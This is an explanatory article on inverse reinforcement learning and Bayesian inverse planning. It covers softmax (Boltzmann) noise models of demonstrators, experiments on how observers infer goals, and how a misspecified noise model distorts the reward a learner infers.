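# Inferring reward from imperfect demonstrations with softmax noise, and what happens when the noise model is wrong

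## What does it mean to infer a reward from imperfect behaviour?

In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent wants from what it does. What the agent wants is represented by a reward function, which assigns each event a number for how good or bad it is for the agent. A reward learner is a program that infers this function, and the demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour it learns from. Psychologists study the closely related question of how an observer judges a person's goal from watching them move about. One answer is inverse planning, which uses Bayes' rule and a model of how people plan to infer the goal from the movements. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat IRL and Bayesian inverse planning as two names for one approach.

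Both fields have to account for people not always doing what would serve them best. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and runs in the opposite direction. She may be behaving erratically while still heading for her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to her next goal. The same movements fit all three explanations, but her goal is different in each. How much an observer should infer from the turn depends on how often people turn round for no good reason, so inferring goals from behaviour also requires a model of people's mistakes.

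The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in reward learning. In robotics, demonstrations often come from operators of differing proficiency (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, 2026). A program could copy what the operators do, but it would copy their clumsiness too. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir argue for inferring the reward instead, because a program that has the reward can compute a new course of action if the environment changes. For copying, it matters little whether the inferred reward is what the demonstrator really wanted, so long as it produces useful behaviour, but it matters a great deal when the purpose is to find out what a person values.

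### A corridor with two destinations

The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process, and a very small maze is enough to show its parts. The maze is a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Square 1 has a library, square 5 has a café, and a walker starts in square 3.

The walker's position is the *state*. The *actions* are to step left, step right or stand still, though a wall blocks one of the steps at each end of the corridor. A transition rule gives the next state for each state and action. In this corridor every step succeeds, but in general chance may play a part. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The *reward* is a number that the walker receives at each move. For someone who wants the café, the reward is −1 for every move until they reach square 5, and 0 after that. Baker and colleagues set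 up the mazes for their experiments similarly. A *policy* gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action.

There is also a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward n moves away is multiplied by γⁿ. In a corridor this short, it is simplest to set γ to 1 and ignore it.

From these parts comes the quantity that the rest of the subject turns on, the *action value* or Q-value. It is the total future reward that the walker can expect after taking a given action in a given state. In its usual form it assumes the best possible choices from then on:

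$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and 𝔼 is the average over any randomness. For a café-goer in square 3, stepping right leaves one more step, so its value is −2. Standing still uses one move and leaves two more, so its value is −3. Stepping left uses one move and leaves three more, so its value is −4. For a library-goer, the values of left and right are swapped.

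Planning starts from a reward, computes action values, and then derives a policy. IRL infers the reward from behaviour, and more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks straight to a café may find it mildly pleasant or may be desperate for coffee, and the path is the same. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an agent keeps returning to a state that leads at random either back to itself or to one of two others. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain the behaviour. They conclude that a reward learner should report a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single answer.

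### Bayes' rule, and the trouble with perfection

Bayes' rule supplies that distribution. For a candidate reward R,

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{P(\text{actions} \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\text{actions})}$$

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward before observing any behaviour. P(actions | R) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this reward would act as the demonstrator did. The denominator only makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. If the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, as Ramachandran and Amir assume, the likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of each action's probability in the state where it was taken.

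The likelihood in Bayes' rule has to come from a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule for what behaviour a given reward produces. The simplest model assumes a perfect demonstrator, who always takes an action with the highest value. The first formal treatment of IRL made this assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) traces that treatment to Ng and Russell in 2000.

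Suppose the walker in the corridor wants to reach the café but absent-mindedly takes one step left from square 3, notices, and then walks right to the café door. The learner starts with even odds between the café and the library, and assumes the walker acts perfectly. A perfect café-goer would never step left from square 3, so that one step reduces the probability of the true reward to zero. No later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability by the likelihood of each new observation. The learner is now certain that the walker wants the library. When the walker turns round, which no perfect library-goer would do, the library's probability also falls to zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

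A longer list of candidate rewards would let the calculation continue, but the only ones to survive would be those under which the blunder was the best action. One of them might include a reward for visiting square 2. Another is the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every path optimal because no action is better than any other. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour has to interpret every mistake as something the demonstrator wanted to do.

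### The softmax rule

The usual remedy is to let the demonstrator choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. The softmax noise model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, does this with one formula:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Each action gets a weight, the exponential of β times its value, and the probability of the action is its share of the total weight. β is called the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 all weights are equal and the choice is random. As β grows, the best action's share grows, and at very large β the demonstrator hardly errs. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), research on inferring rewards typically models human behaviour as noisily rational in this general sense, with higher-value actions more probable.

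With only two actions the formula becomes simpler. If the better action is worth d more than the worse one, its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

as Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, show. The corridor contains such a case. A café-goer who has strayed into square 1 can step right (value −4) or stand still (value −5), so d is 1. The middle column of the table gives the probability of stepping right; the columns on either side show the same calculation for a smaller and a larger gap in value.

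| β | Better action, values differ by 0.1 | Better action, values differ by 1 | Better action, values differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

Each row shows how mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options grows. At β = 2, the demonstrator chooses wrongly about 45 times in 100 when the gap is 0.1, and about once in 400 when it is 3. Levine, Popović and Koltun use a close relative of this rule in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and describe the resulting policy as "more deterministic when the stakes are high". That seems a reasonable first guess about people, who take less care over which of two similar queues to join than over whether it is safe to cross a road. But it is still a specific guess about how errors depend on the stakes. A *lapse*,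 a random choice made with a fixed probability whatever the stakes, would produce a quite different pattern.

The softmax model gives every action some probability, however small, so a single mistake can no longer rule out the true reward. These probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions, so adding 10 to the value of every action leaves them unchanged.

If the learner in the corridor assumes softmax noise instead of perfect behaviour, it can recover from the walker's false start, which only delays its inference. In square 3, at β = 1, a café-goer steps right with probability 0.67, stands still with probability 0.24 and steps left with probability 0.09. For a library-goer, the probabilities of stepping right and left are swapped. The learner again starts from even odds. Its probability that the walker is heading for the café falls to 0.12 after the step left, returns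 to 0.50 when the walker is back in the middle, then rises to 0.88 and finally to 0.98 at the café door.

Ramachandran and Amir built this likelihood into a reward learner, and they describe the parameter as a degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. Baker and colleagues used the same rule to predict what human observers would say about figures moving through mazes. The models apply the formula to slightly different values. Ramachandran and Amir compute action values as though all later choices will be optimal, whereas the agent in Evans and colleagues' model expects noise in its own future choices. Franke and Degen offer several justifications for using an exponential rather than some other rising curve, including random errors in judging the options.

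Papers use conflicting names for β. In physics, which uses the same formula, a higher temperature means more disorder, so a parameter that reduces randomness as it grows is an *inverse* temperature. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses that term, and Ramachandran and Amir correctly give the temperature as 1 divided by their parameter. Skalse and Abate call β itself a temperature parameter, although a higher β means less noise in their formula too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both names for the same symbol, and *Human irrationality* (2021) uses "rationality constant". Whatever the name, if the parameter multiplies the value in the formula, a larger number means more reliable choice.

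### Two unknowns and a doubtful formula

The corridor calculation assumed β = 1. Nothing in the walker's behaviour shows that this value is right, and the inference depends heavily on it, because a higher β makes the learner treat the same step as stronger evidence. After the first step left, the probability of the café is 0.27 if β is 0.5, 0.12 if β is 1, and about 1 in 22,000 if β is 5.

One could try to infer β from the behaviour as well, which is *joint estimation* of the rationality parameter and the reward. But different combinations of β and reward can explain the same behaviour. If every reward doubles and β halves, every probability in the softmax formula is unchanged. Similarly, a detour may be a careless café-goer's mistake or a careful person's deliberate route to an errand, and a learner that knows neither how careful the person is nor what their goal is has to judge both explanations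 from the same few steps.

All of this assumes that the demonstrator errs in the way the softmax describes. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the process that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate argue that some misspecification is unavoidable in practice, because a full account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. Franke and Degen write that a model that treats the softmax as the result of random errors in judging the options "commits itself to a rather specific sort of error".

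People can depart from the softmax model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in many ways. A beginner makes fewer mistakes with practice. Boltzmann rationality does not model learning, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds the assumption that the agent's estimate of the reward improves over time. A demonstrator may also be slightly wrong about the task's objective. In the setting of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this error leaves a bias in the result that more demonstrations cannot remove.

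The hardest cases are *systematic biases*, which push choices in a consistent direction instead of scattering them as noise would. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. If we model this as a daily choice between smoking and abstaining, and the person values abstaining more, the softmax gives abstaining a probability of at least one half for any β. Each day of smoking therefore makes the learner more confident that the person prefers to smoke. A high β would fit the record almost perfectly, but the inferred reward would have the wrong sign.

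## How does inverse planning infer the goal of a noisy actor?

Infants seem to expect others to move efficiently. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, infants repeatedly watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle aside. The infants looked longer when the circle still took its curved path than when it went straight, which suggests the pointless jump surprised them. Infants who had seen the circle jump only over empty space looked equally long at both paths. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, reproduced this pattern with a program that works backwards from movements to goals. The 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues turned the idea into a set of models and tested them against the judgements of adult observers.

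### Planning forwards, then backwards

The 2009 models treat a maze much like the corridor, as a Markov decision process in which every move carries a penalty until the actor (whoever the observer is watching) reaches the goal. The actor can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. The penalty is √2 for a diagonal move, its length, and 1 for a straight move or a pause, so the best plan is the shortest path.

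For each candidate goal g, the model works out how good every action is. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, give the equations in an earlier version of the work. With costs written as positive numbers, they come to this:

$$P(a \mid s,g) \propto e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}, \qquad Q_g(s,a) = -c(a) + V_g(s'), \qquad V_g(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s,g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

Here c(a) is the cost of the move, s′ is the square it leads to, and V is the value of being in a square, which is 0 at the goal. The value of a square is an average over the moves the actor is likely to make from it, including mistakes, so this actor allows for its own future errors. The probabilities and values depend on each other, so a program can start from a guess and recompute both until they stop changing.

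Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a probability for each goal, as it did for the walker in the corridor.

Suppose an actor passes four junctions on the way to one of two goals, A or B. At each junction, one move saves two steps if the goal is A, and the other saves two steps if the goal is B. The values of the two moves differ by 2, so the softmax gives the better move a probability of 0.73 if β is 0.5 and 0.98 if β is 2. Each move towards A multiplies the odds that the goal is A by e^(2β), and each move towards B divides them by the same factor.

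The actor makes three moves for A and one for B. The move for B cancels one of the moves for A, which leaves odds of e^(4β) in favor of A. If A and B were equally likely initially, the probability of A is 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.9997 at β = 2. As in the corridor, the same moves are stronger evidence when β is higher.

### Four ways to account for a detour

This calculation assumes that the actor has one goal from start to finish, a model that Baker and colleagues call M1. Under M1, a move away from the goal can only be noise, and the order of the moves does not affect the result. If the single move towards B came last, M1 would still give A a probability of 0.9997 at β = 2, although most people would suspect that the actor had changed its mind.

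The changing-goal model, M2, allows for that by giving the actor a probability γ of switching goals after each move (this γ is not the discount factor). Suppose β is 2 and the actor has a one-in-four chance of choosing again between A and B after each move. The probability that the actor is now heading for A drops to 0.11 if the move towards B came last, but is 0.997 if it came first. Older moves count for less because they may belong to a goal that the actor has since dropped.

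At the extreme, the actor chooses a goal afresh after every move, so only the latest move is evidence of the current goal. This is the last-movement heuristic, H, under which the goal is probably whatever the actor last moved towards. In the example, one move towards B gives B a probability of 0.98 whatever came before. Other psychologists had proposed similar rules of thumb for how people recognise intentional movement. If H matched people's judgements as well as the other models did, there would be little reason to think observers have any knowledge of planning.

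The subgoal model, M3, covers the woman with a letter to post. With probability κ, the actor has to pass through some other square on the way to the final goal. Subgoals can explain any detour, so an observer who invoked them freely would interpret every random misstep as deliberate. The prior prevents this by making each particular subgoal improbable. If κ = 0.6 is spread evenly over a grid of 136 squares, each possible subgoal has a prior probability of about 0.004, against 0.4 for no subgoal, so the odds against any particular square are about 90 to 1. If a detour through that square is ten times as probable with the subgoal as without it, one detour still leaves the odds at 9 to 1 against. A second such detour through the same square makes the subgoal slightly more likely than not.

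### Testing the models on observers

In the first experiment, 16 people watched clips of a small circle moving across a grid and leaving a trail. The instructions described the circles as intelligent aliens, each with its own goal. The grid had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall in the middle that sometimes had a gap. Each clip stopped partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were compared with it. The 99 clips differed in the position of C, the wall, the path and the stopping point.

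People interpreted the same path differently depending on whether the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid, an actor who walked around it might have been going to either A or B. When there was a gap and the actor still walked around the wall, observers thought B less likely, because an actor going to B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning predicts this without an extra assumption, because a path's efficiency depends on which other routes are available.

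Another 16 people took part in the second experiment, which used 95 clips. Each clip showed a full path and then marked an earlier point on it, and participants judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. M1 and M3 assume that the final goal never changes, so they must give the same answer for every point on a completed path. M2 allows the goal to change. In the junction example with the late turn towards B, the actor is probably going to B now under M2, but was pursuing A at the third junction with a probability of 0.98.

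In the third experiment, participants made predictions instead. Baker and colleagues had tried an earlier version with a cartoon mouse running to a piece of cheese. As the 16 observers watched several runs bend through the same unmarked spot, they grew more confident that the next run would too. In the 2009 version, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal from up to four starting points. After each run, they rated which route it would take from a new starting point, the direct one or one through the suspected subgoal. Some conditions had an obstacle that explained the bend, and in others the detour was longer or shorter.

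To compare the models, Baker and colleagues repeatedly fit each model's parameters to a random subset of the clips, then correlated its predictions for the remaining clips with people's average ratings. This keeps a model from scoring higher merely because it has more parameters.

| Experiment | Observers | M1: fixed goal | M2: changing goal | M3: subgoals | H: last movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
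| 1. Goal partway along the path | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Earlier goal, in hindsight | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Next route | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment H did almost as well as M2, because in most clips the last movement and the whole path pointed to the same goal. The informative clips had a gap and stopped just as the actor cleared the wall. At one such point the last few steps fitted A and B equally well. If the actor had ignored the gap, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas H gave them about the same probability. If the actor then stepped clearly towards B, people switched to B, but M1 still gave A the higher probability. Only M2 matched people well in both cases. The evidence that observers use the whole path, and not just its end, therefore comes from a fairly small number of clips.

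The third experiment separates the models much more sharply. M1 always predicts the direct route. M2 and H, which had to be extended before they could predict new routes, treat each detour as a temporary change of goal and so predict more aimless movement. M3 correctly predicts that people infer a subgoal when paths from different starting points detour through the same square for no visible reason, and that longer detours convince them sooner.

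No single model did best throughout, and Baker and colleagues suggest that observers choose whichever kind of explanation best suits the behaviour. To test whether this would be sensible, they calculated the marginal likelihood of each model, which is the probability of the clips themselves under that model, averaged over the values of its parameters. A flexible model is therefore penalised for spreading probability over paths that did not occur. The table gives the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and the value closest to zero is best.

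| Experiment | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −773.6 | −641.9 | −651.6 | −778.5 |
| 2 | −1118.5 | −832.4 | −860.1 | −1068.1 |
| 3 | −457.2 | −294.3 | −236.5 | −391.5 |

In each experiment, the model that best explains the paths also best matches the observers. If the scores are natural logarithms, the gap of 9.7 between M2 and M3 in the first experiment makes the paths about 16,000 times as probable under M2. The two rankings differ below first place. In the first experiment, H explains the paths worse than any other model, yet its judgments correlate with the observers' at 0.96. In the second, M3 is a close second at explaining the paths but matches the observers poorly. The table shows that the observers' preferred explanation was reasonable for these clips, but a model's fit to the paths would be a poor guide to how closely it matches the observers.

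### When a missing goal looks like noise

Each model has its own best-fitting β, which in the first experiment was 0.5 for M1, 2.0 for M2 and 2.5 for both M3 and H. At a junction where the right move saves two steps, an actor with β = 0.5 chooses wrongly 27 times in 100, and an actor with β = 2.0 about 2 times in 100. The observers and clips were the same for all the models, which differed only in the goals they allowed.

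M1 fit best with a low β because some of the actors turned. With a high β, a few early steps towards A would have made A so probable under M1 that later steps towards B could not have changed the inferred goal in time, whereas people changed their answers at once. Lowering β weakens all the evidence, including the early steps, and this brought M1 somewhat closer to people's ratings. M2 and M3 could explain a turn as a new goal or an errand, without assuming that the actor was clumsy. The behaviour that M1 treated as random was mostly purposeful, but M1 could not represent the purpose. The report later considers whether a low fitted β can therefore serve as a warning that a model is missing something.

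The exact values matter less than this contrast. Baker and colleagues' 2007 paper reports correlations for the first two experiments over a grid of β values. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model's correlation stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 as β increased sixteenfold, from 0.25 to 4. For one version of the changing-goal model, it rose from 0.92 to a peak of 0.98 at β = 2, then fell to 0.96. Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the ratings. It is much less sensitive to whether the predictions are all too confident or not confident enough, which is mainly what β controls.

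β also moved from one experiment to the next. For M2 it fell from 2.0 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, and for M3 it reached 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. The instructions in the second experiment mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led people to expect erratic behaviour. Judging in hindsight may also have been harder, so that people were less sure of their own answers. The second reason has nothing to do with the actor. An observer who hesitates over a rating produces the same flattened probabilities as an observer who thinks the actor careless, and the fit cannot separate the two. As for the high value in the third experiment, the paths there were simply less noisy.

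### A theory of actors and the behaviour of actors

The experimenters designed the paths through these mazes, so the only human behaviour in the data is the observers' ratings. Baker and colleagues chose β to match those ratings, so its value describes how much error observers seem to expect. It does not measure how often people go wrong when they walk somewhere, or whether they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

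Psychology and reward learning use the softmax for different purposes. A psychologist who wants to predict what an observer will conclude needs a good model of the observer's theory, even if that theory is false, whereas a reward learner needs a good model of the demonstrator. If people assume that others choose according to a softmax, they will conclude that a smoker who wishes to quit prefers smoking. The softmax would then predict the observers' conclusion well, but a reward learner that used it would misjudge what the smoker wants.

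Even as evidence about observers, the experiments tell us more about goals than about noise. All four models use the softmax and differ in which goals an observer considers, so the experiments did not test the softmax against another error rule, such as a fixed rate of lapses. Longer detours suggested a subgoal more strongly, which fits the softmax. That finding would also fit lapses, because a longer detour takes more wrong steps and each would need a separate lapse.

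Baker and colleagues list the assumption that actors choose by expected value among several that future research should test, and they leave open why a rational model predicts observers' judgments so well. People may navigate nearly optimally and have accurate expectations of how others do it. Alternatively, people's theory of how others act may be a simplification, much as their intuitions about moving objects are simpler than physics. Baker and colleagues also propose recording how the observers themselves plan routes in the same mazes, then checking whether inverting those measured habits predicts how the observers interpret others.

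### Actors who do not know everything

In the 2009 mazes the actor can see everything. Much ordinary behaviour only makes sense if the observer allows for ignorance, and an observer who assumes full knowledge can mistake a false belief for carelessness. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to actors with incomplete or false beliefs.

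In one example, a hungry student leaves the office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it, looks round the corner of a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

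The model reaches the same conclusion by adding two stages before the choice of action. The actor first sees whatever is in its line of sight, then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about what is parked where. Finally, it chooses an action by applying the softmax to values that depend on those beliefs and on how much it likes each truck. This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The observer runs all three stages for many combinations of initial beliefs and preferences, and finds which combinations would probably have produced the path.

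In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's preferences and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 online participants learned the actor's order of preference among three food carts, saw only the actor's path, and judged where the carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions and with a formula that used only movement cues. The table gives cross-validated correlations with people's judgements and the best-fitting β for each experiment.

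| Model | Preferences | Beliefs | Cart locations | β, trucks | β, carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Actor knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 9.0 | 0.25 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 | none | none |

Removing beliefs from the model also worsens its inferences about preferences, because a preference or a belief can explain the same action. An actor who walks past a truck may dislike it or may hope for something better round the corner. The movement formula predicts beliefs about as well as the full model does, but it needs separate weights for every kind of judgement and does worst on preferences. The full model's fit of 0.91 for preferences mostly reflects differences between seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the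 far spot and returning. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no further relation to people's preference ratings.

The fitted values of β complicate the lesson from M1. The model that leaves out ignorance fits best with a very high β for the trucks and a very low β for the carts, so an omission can evidently raise or lower the fitted value.

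The food-truck studies also provide little evidence about how observers treat real blunders. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe an earlier analysis with 78 scenarios. In five of them, the student took a longer route to check the hidden spot when a shorter one was open, which no combination of beliefs and preferences could justify. They analysed those five separately, and the 2017 paper analyses only the other 73. Observers would have had the most need to attribute a move to error in these five scenarios, so these would have been the hardest test of the noise rule.

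By 2017, Baker and colleagues distinguished more strongly between how people behave and how we expect them to behave. Experiments in behavioural economics often show people failing to maximise expected utility, and most readers find this surprising. Baker and colleagues take that surprise as a clue that our theories of other minds could be "rational to the core" even where the minds are not. People may be applying a theory that works for simple actions, like walking to lunch, to areas where nobody plans that well.

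### The softmax in recent work

Inverse planning still relies on the softmax rule, though some models now place the error in planning by limiting how far ahead the actor searches. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the softmax to study when people choose to watch others. Participants search a grid for a treasure chest. A coloured barrier may block the way, and only one of several wizards holds the amulet that opens it. At each turn, the participant can take a step or watch a computer-controlled character take one. The character usually knows where the amulet is but may be looking for a different chest.

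The model infers the character's goal and beliefs from its moves, predicts where the character would go next under each possibility, and keeps observing only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of waiting. It models the character's choices as a softmax over the remaining cost of the best plan. Across four experiments, its predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.90 to 0.95. Three reduced models, which lacked the inference about minds, the weighing of costs, or both, did worse, but none of them replaced the softmax with another model of error. Ying and colleagues justify the softmax on the practical ground that the inference still works when the character makes poor moves.

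An earlier version of the game gives a small hint about how much error people expect. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested 222 participants, excluded 16 for low scores, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the model and the rest. People tended to watch slightly longer than the model did. Ying and colleagues suggest that participants thought the character's last move might be a mistake, and waited a step or two for confirmation. If so, they expected a character controlled by a planning program to make more errors than the model's β implied.

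## How do reward-learning systems use the same noise model?

Baker and colleagues' first experiment had three possible goals, so a program could score each one with Bayes' rule. Reward learners usually have more possibilities to consider. For example, a person tidying a kitchen may care about both speed and not breaking glasses, and the learner has to work out how much each matters. If the learner looks for a separate reward for every state, a grid of 16 squares with ten possible rewards per square allows 10¹⁶ reward functions.

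Bayesian IRL (2007) and maximum-entropy IRL (2008) are two approaches to this larger problem. Both use a softmax, but they apply it to different options and return different kinds of answer.

### Bayesian IRL returns a distribution

Ramachandran and Amir's learner observes pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took there. As in the corridor, the likelihood of a candidate reward is the product of the softmax probabilities of these actions, computed from action values that assume optimal later choices. The prior matters more here than it did with three goals, because a short demonstration provides little information about places the demonstrator never went near. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows nothing about the task. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they prefer a prior concentrated around zero.

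The result is a posterior over rewards, which a program can only explore by sampling. The program starts from a random reward and proposes a small change. If the new reward is more probable, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, it samples each reward in proportion to that reward's posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir average the samples and prove that the best policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss. The single most probable reward would be a worse summary because the posterior typically has several peaks.

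Each proposed reward requires solving the planning problem again, perhaps thousands of times in all. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by proposing action values instead. Computing rewards from action values is much easier, because the immediate reward is the action's value minus the discounted value of the next state.

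Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated demonstrators that were not softmax agents. One had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method still inferred rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, which assumes a perfect demonstrator. A softmax model can evidently work better than assuming perfection, even when it is the wrong model. Comparing it with a model of short-sighted planning would have been a harder test.

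Ramachandran and Amir also treated β as known, but in practice someone has to choose it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) set β to 50 for tasks whose reward depends on past events, such as having picked up the coffee before reaching the office. If β was too low, rewards that fitted the data worse could look more plausible than the true one. If it was too high, similar rewards had such different likelihoods that the search got stuck. Because β was chosen partly to keep the search moving, it does not measure how often the demonstrator errs. An agent trained on the best reward found did better than the noisy demonstrator in two of three tasks and equally well in the third.

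### Maximum-entropy IRL starts from whole paths

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn taxi drivers' route preferences from the complete paths of 25 drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They described each path by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that a path's reward is a weighted sum of these features. They therefore had to learn only 22 weights instead of a separate value for each of more than 300,000 road segments.

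The learner looks for a probability distribution over paths that has the same average features as the drivers' paths. Many distributions do. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, because it adds no preference among paths beyond what the averages require. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}}$$

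where ζ is a path, f its features and θ the weights. This is again a softmax, but its options are whole paths. It has no separate β, because larger weights have the same effect as a larger β. To fit the weights, the learner adjusts them until the features it predicts match the features it observed, which is also the point of maximum likelihood.

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a point estimate, a single set of weights, while Bayesian IRL returns a posterior. The two methods can differ in this way even when they use the same noise rule. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, Bayesian IRL can use the maximum-entropy likelihood, or any other behavioural model that provides a likelihood.

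On trips held back from training, the path rated most probable by Ziebart and colleagues' softmax over paths shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route. The figure was 77.3% for a softmax over action values and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The two softmax models differed more in the probabilities they gave to real routes. On average, the path model made these routes nearly three times as probable, if the reported scores are natural logarithms. Nobody knew the drivers' true preferences, so these measures of prediction cannot show which model inferred them better.

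### Three softmax rules in one maze

Papers describe all of these demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational, but they would behave differently in the same maze. Suppose a walker enters a maze at a fork and cannot turn back. The left passage has a gate that is open half the time. Reaching the exit takes 2 moves if the gate is open and 6 if the walker has to go around it, an average of 4. The right passage leads to a second fork, and the whole route from entrance to exit takes 4 moves whichever branch the walker chooses. Each move has a reward of −1, and β is 1.

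| Softmax over | Left passage | Right, upper branch | Right, lower branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Soft action values | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Whole trajectories | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Bayesian IRL uses optimal action values. Left and right are both worth −4 on average, so the walker is equally likely to choose either, and does the same at the second fork.

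A *soft* value adds something for having a choice. It replaces the maximum in the usual definition with a smoother function:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_a e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

This equals the average value of the walker's noisy choice plus a bonus, which is the entropy of that choice divided by β. With two equal branches the bonus is ln 2, about 0.69, so going right is worth −3.31 and the walker is twice as likely to go right as left. The actors in Baker and colleagues' mazes also allow for their own future noise, but their values are plain averages without the bonus, so such an actor would go left half the time in this maze.

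A softmax over trajectories compares each path with every other path. If the left passage always took 4 moves, the three paths would be equally probable, just as with soft values. Ziebart and colleagues use a similar maze without a gate to argue against the softmax over optimal action values, because it favours routes with fewer turnings even when the reward is the same. With the gate, the softmax over trajectories and soft values give different predictions. The 2008 model handles chance by weighting each path by the exponential of its reward and by the probability of its random events. The exponential gives a lucky trip far more weight than an unlucky one, so the left passage looks attractive although it is no shorter on average. Under this distribution, 98% of the walkers who go left find the gate open.

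Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a risk-seeking bias. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the bias by counting only the uncertainty in the agent's actions, given what the agent has seen so far. Their method produces the softmax over soft values. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this method the most popular formulation of IRL.

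The choice of rule changes what a learner infers from the same behaviour and the same β. Suppose half of all walkers go left. A learner that uses optimal action values infers that they like both sides equally. With soft values, it infers that the left passage has an attraction worth 0.69 moves, since otherwise fewer walkers would take it. With whole trajectories, it infers that they dislike the left passage by 0.63 moves.

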